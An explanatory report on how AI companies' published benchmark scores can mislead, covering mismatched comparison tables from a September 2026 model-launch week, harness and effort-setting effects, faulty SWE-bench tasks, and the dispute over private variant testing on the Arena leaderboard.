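If companies game the benchmarks they publicise, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. To test this, Ho and colleagues estimated models' capability twice, once from nine recent benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported and once from ten that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress by the leading models. This difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random, 10% to 37%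 of the splits gave a gap at least as large, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale.

This is a weak test because it has few benchmarks and sorts them crudely. A single mention by one company classed a benchmark as publicised, so a benchmark that seven of the eight developers ignored counts the same as one that all eight trained for. The result also points slightly in the same direction as the GPQA gaps. The two studies do not come from separate teams either. Three of the five people on the Rosetta Stone paper work at Epoch AI, and the other two work at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. Together, the studies make large, widespread inflation unlikely, but they do not rule out a small amount.

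### Gemini Pro and o3

Outsiders who tried to repeat some company-reported scores got lower ones. In 2023 Google reported that Gemini Pro scored 71.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with five solved examples in each prompt. An outside team got 65.22% that year with nominally the same method. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites both scores while arguing that companies report selectively on their models.

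The cause may have been more innocent, because MMLU scores were very sensitive to the harness, the software that sets a model's prompts, tools, time limits and retries during a test. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes a Llama model from Meta that scored about 30% lower on MMLU under one widely used harness than under two others, because of tiny differences in prompt formatting. A gap of 6.6 points between two teams therefore does not prove that either did anything wrong.

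The dispute over OpenAI's o3 was more serious. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems of which earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had allowed the model much more computing time in December, the version it released was not the one it had shown, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. The 25% was probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but OpenAI never released that system to customers.

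OpenAI's involvement in the test made matters worse. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and agreed with Epoch to keep their partnership quiet until o3 came out. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and promised only verbally not to train on them. Branford and Kraft argue that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which goes too far. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had been its funder. But people who read the December announcement could not have known about the funding or the access.

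### Four launches in one week

Epoch compared each company's score with a second run of the same model. Readers more often compare scores from different companies, which is valid only if the tests match.

The first week of September 2026 gave a good opportunity to check whether the scores in company reports are accurate and can be compared, because four companies presented new models and published tables comparing them with rivals. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 the next day. Google and OpenAI also made major model announcements that week, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra.

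Several of these tables include some of the same older models, such as Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each model's scores should be the same across tables. The figures below come from Anthropic's system card and from *Muse Spark 1.3*, Meta's product page for the new model.

| Benchmark | Model | In Anthropic's table | In Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
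| OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks only | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 31.4% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (a rating) | Claude Opus 5 | 1824 | 1824 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (a rating) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1711 | 1710 |

OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 long tasks in which a model operates a computer with mouse and keyboard. Google's table also lists 75.4% for Opus 5, but Google copied that score from Anthropic's announcement, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's figure. Marie (2026) found the source of the score in Google's notes on its methods and reported it in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, a newsletter article that compares the four launches.

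Meta's figure is most likely lower because the test had changed. The benchmark's makers released a revised set of tasks in August and then corrected it further. Anthropic reran Opus 5 on the new tasks, with some extra fixes it had reported to the makers, and warned that the results were "not directly comparable" with those from earlier releases. Meta published its table a day later without noting which release the 68.3% belongs to, so it may well be a score on the old tasks. Such revisions are common. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, fixed more than 300 issues in the original benchmark when it released a verified version.

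The AutomationBench figures are harder to reconcile. The software company Zapier built this benchmark to test how well agents carry out business workflows. Meta's figure for Opus 5 is nearly twice Anthropic's, and its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than twice Anthropic's. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, gives 26.2% for Opus 5, close to Anthropic's number. Marie suspects the gap comes from some mixture of differences in benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets and scoring. Scoring alone could explain it, since Opus 5's score for whole tasks on OSWorld 2.0 is about half its score with partial credit, and a similar difference in rules on AutomationBench would have the same effect.

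Comparing scores from different companies' reports can badly mislead readers. Meta reports 49.6% on AutomationBench for its new model, Muse Spark 1.3, and Anthropic reports 31.4% for its new model, Fable 5.1, which suggests that Meta is far ahead. But in Meta's own table, Muse Spark 1.3 is slightly behind Opus 5, which is weaker than Fable 5.1 on this benchmark according to Anthropic.

The GDPval-AA ratings agree because they all come from one independent evaluator, Artificial Analysis. It runs all the models on the same 220 professional tasks and rates them by blind comparison of their work.

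### How a table misleads without a false number

Each score in these tables may be correct for the conditions under which it was measured, but the scores are hard to compare across columns. A company's staff usually run new tests on its own model and take many of its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Anthropic generally takes them from the rivals' own documents or from public leaderboards. Earlier in the year, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* similarly listed rivals' self-reported scores unless otherwise noted.

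Marie found signs of the same practice in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra. The table's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 has the same four numbers as Anthropic's (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3), followed by Google's 19.1 for a Gemini model. This is strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI copied them.

Scores that different companies report on the same benchmark come from separate experiments. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, Muse Spark 1.3 launched with a score of 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra with 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash with 73.7% and Fable 5.1 with 67.4%. Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that its model outperformed most larger frontier models on this benchmark. But one task counts for about 0.9 percentage points, so Gemini trails Muse Spark by about two tasks and GPT-6 Astra by less than half a task. Small differences in how each company ran the test could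 easily reverse the order of these three models. Fable 5.1's much lower score can also be disputed, because Anthropic found that the hidden tests had failed some of the model's solutions for being more thorough than the task required.

Using an old version of a benchmark can also reverse the order of two models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Meta used in its table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8% and Opus 5 scores 86.7%. On version 4.0, which Anthropic used, Opus 5 scores 52.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 37.3%. Benchmarks with similar names can also be mistaken for each other. Google reported 54.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on HLE-Verified, the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, while Anthropic reported 60.9% for Fable 5.1 on the original without tools. Models tend to score higher on the corrected version, so the real gap between the two may be wider than 6 points.

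Companies also choose which rival models to compare theirs with. Leech and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 at launch although OpenAI already offered the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. They list this among 44 practices that can make a result look better than it is, but they don't estimate how common each one is.

**Effort settings.** Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, with steps such as medium, high, "xhigh" and "max". More reasoning costs more and usually raises the score. In Meta's table, the OSWorld 2.0 score rises from 47.6% for Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh to 66.9% for Muse Spark 1.3 at max. Some of that improvement may come from the higher setting rather than the new model. Anthropic's chart for Chartography, a test of reading unusual graphs, compares its own models at max with Gemini 3.7 Flash at medium, using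 a Gemini score that the benchmark's makers had published. Anthropic labelled the settings, but only in small print.

The highest effort setting does not always give the best score. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of software changes, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, with 63.6%, and scored lower at higher settings because it made edits that nobody had requested. Anthropic reported this and also disclosed that the older Fable 5 had reached 64.9%. It found that an instruction to be brief reduced the unwanted edits, but it published the lower score from the official test.

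**Harnesses.** The same model can do much better or worse depending on the software around it. According to Marie, SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. A more recent example is OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic got 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5 when it supplied the documents as extracted text. Databricks, which made the benchmark, got 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, when it supplied them as images. Safeguards can matter too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model apart from its safeguards, scored 55.8%.

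A harness can include another AI model that marks the answers. For DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic had to replace the original marker, a Gemini model that Google no longer offered, with one of its own Claude models. DRACO's creators had found that changing the marker could move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Such scores can still rank models that one company tested together, but they can't be compared with scores from another company's test.

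**Partial task sets.** A company may have good reasons to leave out some of a benchmark's tasks, but its score may then not be comparable with other companies' scores. ProgramBench has 200 tasks in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version. Anthropic excluded 34 of them because even the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests, and it dropped the six-hour time limit. Its 87.6% for Fable 5.1 covers only the other 166 tasks. For BenchCAD, a test of engineering drawing with 17,900 items, Anthropic ran its own models on a random 1,000 items and showed their scores beside OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on the full set. Anthropic says that its sample scores have historically been within 0.01 of the full result, on a scale from 0 to 1, so sampling probably had little effect on the comparison.

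A company might pick the subset after seeing the results, which Leech and colleagues call "subset hacking". Before it tested anything on a legal benchmark of 1,251 problems, Anthropic guarded against this by identifying 16 faulty problems to exclude. Repairing problems can also make scores harder to compare. For its first Muse Spark model in April 2026, Meta fixed the tests for five SWE-bench Verified problems, including three whose tests failed even the official solutions. Meta disclosed the fixes in its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, but a rival that had not made them would have faced a slightly harder benchmark.

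**Many attempts.** Some scores come from several attempts at each question. Averaging the attempts is harmless, since it makes the score steadier without raising it on average. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds is different. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then its chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

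If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Meta counted any success in five attempts as a pass on ZeroBench, a set of hard visual puzzles, because the official leaderboard does, and it labelled the result accordingly. The score would be misleading only if compared with a rival's single-attempt score.

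Taking a majority vote has a similar effect. If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, the right answer will usually be the most common one across 32 attempts. When Google launched Gemini, it compared Gemini's majority-vote score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary score. Leech and colleagues classify this as a way of weakening a rival, because GPT-4 Turbo did not get the same advantage. Epoch checked GPQA partly to look for majority voting, and found no evidence of it.

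A chart whose axis doesn't start at zero can make a small difference in scores look large. Suppose a company plots OSWorld 2.0 scores of 77.9% for Fable 5.1 and 75.4% for Opus 5 as two bars. If the axis starts at zero, Fable's bar is 3% taller. If it starts at 70%, the bars are 7.9 and 5.4 units high, so Fable's is 46% taller. The model welfare section of Anthropic's system card has charts with shortened axes, and the company notes there that "differences between bars are visually magnified", but many readers will see the charts without the caption.

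### When it is proper to copy a score

Companies have good reason to quote their rivals' published scores, because a company that tests a competitor's model itself may choose poor prompts or unsuitable tools, by accident or on purpose. Meta acknowledged in April that its setup "may not be specifically tuned" for other companies' models. For most benchmarks, it therefore ran those models itself and reported either its own result or the maker's, whichever was higher. For coding and agent tasks, it used the makers' figures where they existed. These rules favour the rivals, but they also mean that scores in the same row of a table may come from different setups.

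Marie considers copying a score acceptable when the company names the source and the test conditions are the same. To check the conditions, a reader needs to know the benchmark version, the harness, the effort setting and whether anyone left out tasks. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench row for GPT-5.6 Sol nearly meets this standard. The 37.3% comes from the public leaderboard, where the model ran at maximum effort in Codex, OpenAI's coding program. Anthropic ran its own models in its coding program, Claude Code, and got results close to those on the same leaderboard. Because each model ran in its maker's program, the row compares the products people use, but it can't separate the model's effect on the score from the program's.

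Copying scores works best when one independent organisation has tested all the models, as with GDPval-AA. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also tests the models itself on its CursorBench, measuring both their scores and their cost per task. These organisations have interests of their own, but less reason to favour one AI company's model over another's.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) lists the source of rivals' scores for each benchmark. Some came from public leaderboards, and Google computed others itself. But such notes are often far from the table. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's model card refers readers to a separate web page for the evaluation methods, and someone who sees the table in a social media post will probably not look for that page.

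Even a carefully copied score can go out of date, because companies change their models after release, and customers may no longer be able to use the version tested at launch. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about a hundred short tests on the leading models every day from 17 to 31 August 2026, and the top three frequently swapped places. Much of this may be chance, because with so few tests, one wrong answer lowers a score by about a point. But in an earlier trial, they saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, and OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July.

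### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Careful testing is of little use if the benchmark is faulty. The clearest example is SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's set of real software problems, which uses each project's own tests to check whether a model's fix works. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured the coding ability of the leading models.

Ganhotra gives the reasons. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function in the official solution. Others were too broad and checked for behaviour the description had not requested. The tasks and their solutions had also been public for so long that models might have learned them in training.

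These faults make each other worse. A model that works out its own correct fix can fail a narrow test, while a model that remembers the official solution will pass it. So a higher score could reflect better memory as well as better programming. Wang and colleagues, whose AI tool audits benchmarks for faults, found that removing the bad tasks raised the average score by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of the models.

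OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited that part, with five software engineers reviewing each suspicious task, and found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It then withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it. Ganhotra points out that in both cases OpenAI published its conclusion without listing which tasks had failed the audit, so outsiders can't calculate scores on only the tasks that passed.

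Companies kept reporting SWE-bench Pro scores. In September, Anthropic reported 81.2% for Fable 5.1 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 70%, so Fable 5.1 must have passed some broken tasks. It may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered a solution, or the tests may have accepted a wrong answer. OpenAI added a note about memorisation to its SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic put a similar footnote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7.

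Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes any audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot run. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, but did not give results for other companies' models or explain how it had checked the tasks. Companies do not always report the top score on their own private tests, though. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8 on the company's internal measure of how well agents follow instructions, behind Opus 5 at 59.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5.

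## How does private testing affect a leaderboard decided by user votes?

Arena, the leaderboard on which visitors vote between two unnamed models, avoids several of the problems with companies' comparison tables. One organisation runs every model, and users keep supplying new questions, so there is no fixed answer key for a model to memorise. But companies still decide which models to enter, and Arena lets them test unreleased models under code names and see the results before choosing what to release. A company that tests many versions and releases only the highest scorer can get too high a score, even if every vote is honest.

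In 2025 a group of researchers and Arena's organisers publicly disagreed about the size of this effect. The effect's size depends on how much of a score is luck, which depends on how Arena calculates the score.

### How votes become a score

Each vote settles one contest between two models, which Arena calls a battle. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also suits chess and other sports. It gives every model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

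P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%. Arena scores are the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely.

The method can rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C, then A's rating is about 200 points above C's, and A should beat C about 76% of the time. This works only if voters ask similar kinds of questions in all the battles, because a model that beats another on one kind of question may lose to it on a different kind.

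The leading models have very similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model had a win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place. Under the score formula, that is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place. LMArena's announcement of *Arena-Rank*, its public ranking code, includes sample output in which six models from five companies are within about 12 points of each other. A small increase in win rate can therefore move a model up several places.

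### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model that people could download was a different one. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported Maverick's second place, then added a correction because he had missed Meta's statement that the score belonged to an experimental version.

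Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In them, the model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and many emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena complained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit people's preferences. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to an 11 April social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

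Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's wording was accurate but easy to misread. A fall of 30 places is too large to be mostly luck, so voters must have preferred the experimental version.

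### The audit of Arena

At the end of that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much private testing had taken place before the launch. Their data covered about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers (the companies and laboratories that supply models).

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. The researchers disclosed this and explained that they had started the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. The other five worked at universities or at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on Arena. NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later that year, with an abstract that no longer named Meta, Google or OpenAI.

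Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to detect them while they were running. Between January and March 2025, their program took part in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models who had trained them. Arena discards battles in which a response reveals a model's identity, so the program did not affect the scores. Responses from models with code names such as "kronus" and "polus" identified them as Llama, trained by Meta.

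The researchers identified 64 private models this way. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10, Amazon 7 and OpenAI 3. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them and 14 more never gave a usable answer. Meta was preparing Llama 4 during these three months, so its lead over other companies may have been unusual.

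Private testing may have started well before 2025. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took first place the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that one company could take the lead twice in a week without testing several versions at once, but the evidence is circumstantial.

A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every question users send to that model. The researchers estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%. Private variants add to a company's share. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

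Arena also shows some models more often than others. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of sampled battles, compared with 3.4% for the Allen Institute's most frequent model. Each figure comes from one day and only 100 to 200 battles. Picking the busiest day exaggerates the figures somewhat, but not enough to explain a tenfold difference.

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had been silently removed, meaning they took part in an average of ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Counting both kinds of removal, about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones had been removed, a fairly small gap.

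Removing a model can distort the ranking if users' questions change afterwards. Arena's questions did change. For example, Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, and made the second kind more common over time. Model D was poor at the first kind and good at the second. When they removed D halfway through, its score stayed too low and the order of the other models changed. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how much it affected Arena's real ranking, because the researchers chose the win rates themselves.

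### Picking the best of several variants

Suppose a company privately tests ten identical copies of a model. Different voters judge each copy, so the scores differ by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the mean. Statisticians call picking the highest score best-of-N selection, where N is the number of attempts.

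The size of the gain depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that, for a model facing opponents of similar strength, the standard deviation of the random error in a score is

347 ÷ √(number of votes)

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's score is 6.3 points, so the best of ten identical copies should score about 10 points too high. With a few hundred votes, the error can be about 14 points, and the best of ten would score about 21 points too high.

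Cohere submitted two identical copies of its Aya Vision 8B model to the leaderboard. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. It also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap in the first test must be luck, since the copies were the same. The 38-point gap in the second is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so the two versions probably did differ in strength.

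Gains from luck shrink as new people vote. If Arena counts old and new votes together, a 10-point gain from 3,000 private votes falls to 6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 5 after 3,000. If it counts only the new votes, the gain disappears at once, as Hays and colleagues point out.

Real differences between variants have a lasting effect. Companies usually finish training with several candidates that differ in their final adjustments. Singh and colleagues use an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. In the table, the first two columns of gains come from luck, and the last shows the gain that remains once the effect of luck fades.

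| Variants tested | Luck, 3,000 votes each | Luck, a few hundred votes each | Lasting gain if true scores vary by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 28 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 31 | 43 |

These figures assume that the variants' scores are independent and follow a bell curve. If so, a company whose variants average 1200 could test ten, release the one that scores highest, and usually rank above a rival that entered a single model with a true score of 1210.

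A company that gains 29 points in this way has released a model that voters prefer to its average variant. But that preference may reflect taste rather than wider ability. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Arena's voters tend to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, and the experimental Maverick suggests how far a company can tailor a model to such tastes.

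Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps mainly on Arena. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in the final training data, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with an AI model choosing the better answer to each question. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra wins did not come with broader knowledge.

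Recent Arena data may be especially useful because users repeat questions. Of the single-question conversations that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. However, the study provides no evidence of what other companies did with their Arena data.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed many of these claims, and its objection to the largest figure was strong. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points. Arena objected that this figure came from an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that the simulation had mixed up luck with real differences between variants. It also argued that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's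 purpose.

The claim of a 100-point gain does not hold up, and even the revised paper is inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The paper and Arena nearly agree on the gain from luck alone. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but its formula somewhat overstates the average, and a more exact calculation gives about 14. Arena's estimate is 11 points, which is still worth about four places because the models are only about three points apart. Arena measured only luck, so its estimate does not include gains from choosing between variants that truly differ.

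Arena similarly argued that the scores of Cohere's identical copies were not evidence of any difference in quality, because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, and it is also what the researchers were trying to show. A company can pick the copy that happened to score higher, and readers who look only at the ranking will see a better model. This would matter less if Arena gave models with overlapping margins the same rank, but it did not allow ties when Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026.

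The two sides also defined open models differently. Arena put the open models' share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%, a figure that covers only models with fully open licences. In the revised paper, these models have 8.9% of the data and open-weight models have 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure, but it still leaves proprietary models with about 61%. Arena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this is better for users. This policy is reasonable, but it gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

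Replying to claims of preferential treatment, Arena said that any provider could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least some of Cohere's models were part of the researchers' own experiment. The evidence shows that a few companies, above all Meta, used private testing much more than others, but the audit doesn't show that Arena turned anyone away. OpenAI, with three private models, is a poor example of a favoured company.

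Private testing was not entirely secret either. Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* advertised more than 300 pre-release tests. But in its reply Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing rules were unclear, so a narrower complaint about their clarity still holds.

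Arena's objection to the training experiment is also partly right. Singh and colleagues described the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain, but they measured it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so Arena scores would not necessarily rise by a similar amount. They report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and human votes, but that came from comparing many models and might not hold for one trained on Arena's questions. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena-style questions improves a model's results on such questions.

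Arena had first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't simply report their highest test score. Willison found this disappointing, because a company can still test dozens of variants, release the one that did best and leave the others' scores unpublished. He asked for a footnote beside each top model with the number of variants tested and all their scores. The Decoder reported that Arena's organisers also called it "a positive thing" if testing helped models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair defence of Arena as a measure of what its users like, but a less convincing one for readers who treat the ranking as a measure of general ability.

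### Arena's rules now

Arena's rules have changed since then. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of 30 April 2026, allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard. A model qualifies if people can download it or use it through a public service. It can also qualify through an early release on Arena itself, but only if the company meets several conditions:

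- The company must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score's publication.
- It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- It must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest the model. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, or removed it once people noticed the difference. In *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later rewording of the rules, Arena also requires models to be available globally.

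Arena still allows companies to test several variants privately. It tests each one under its own code name until the variant has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it, then gives the company the results privately. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and does not require anyone to publish how many were tested or their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, suggesting three variants at a time, and for mandatory disclosure.

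Arena has dealt with luck more thoroughly. Since 18 September 2025, it has marked the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In its reply to the paper, Arena had promised this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers every company but has no stated threshold. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models and says it reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores, but reweighting can't make up for the votes a retired model doesn't get on newer kinds of questions.

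Arena also tries to separate quality from other influences on votes. In May 2026 it found that some voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if another model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation. Arena has also launched a ranking that considers both factual accuracy and users' preferences, which should make it harder for a model to climb through style alone. Dishonest votes from outsiders are a separate problem.

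Even when every public model is scored on new votes, a company can still release several near-copies of a model, each with its own chance of a lucky score. Suppose ten companies each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%. Hays and colleagues simulated this with Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026, treating them as the models' true quality and generating new votes at random. A single extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes, such as coding.

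They propose making each company rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than one its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1050 and the second 1070, both get 1050. The company's best result is always the score of its top-ranked copy, so the second copy brings almost no advantage.

Companies might not rank their models honestly, though. A company with a strong open-weight model might put it first so that a closed model's poor result doesn't hurt it, even if the closed model is better. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring a company's ranking wherever there are enough votes to separate its models clearly.

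## Do upvotes, stars and popular posts find good research or make it influential?

Arena's voters choose between two answers, but people upvote a paper or star a GitHub project without comparing it with another. Even so, papers that collect stars and shares often collect citations later. This may be because readers spotted good work early, so the counts predict influence, or because the attention brought the citations, so the counts help cause influence.

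Upvotes, stars and popular posts can both pick out a good paper and make it more influential, but the two claims need different evidence. To show that a signal predicts an outcome, researchers must record the signal before the outcome and test the forecast on papers they did not use to build it. They don't need to know why the forecast works. To show that attention causes influence, they must estimate how influential the same papers would have been without it, most cleanly by choosing at random which papers get the attention.

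Most of the studies measure influence by citations, which are a poor guide to whether a paper is right. According to *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024), the most cited papers are often those that help other people make progress, such as datasets, tools, benchmarks and surveys, and the most cited paper on a topic "is rarely the first, last or best". The Adam paper became one of the most cited in machine learning because people use the algorithm, even though its proof was faulty. Researchers also cite a company's technical report whenever they use its model, whether or not they believe its scores. So even a signal that predicted citations perfectly would pick out useful and famous papers, some of which would be wrong.

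### How a paper reaches Daily Papers

People choose which papers appear on Hugging Face's Daily Papers page before users upvote them. According to Hugging Face, authors can claim a paper, which links it to their account, and can then submit papers to the page, including other people's. *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?* (Wolf and Ríos, 2026) names the page's main curator as AK, the online name of Ahsen Khaliq.

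It can be hard to tell from outside why a paper did not reach the Daily Papers homepage. *My paper was indexed successfully but never appeared on the Daily Papers*, a post by Lance1573 on the company's forum, describes a paper that was still missing from the homepage after several days, even though it had a page on the site, a claimed author, a linked dataset and several upvotes. Someone with access to the company's internal messages replied that staff learn of claims through an automatic notification, which might have gone missing, and that they can reject a claim if they can't verify the author. The same person also asked whether Lance1573 had submitted the paper, so the cause may have been a missed step.

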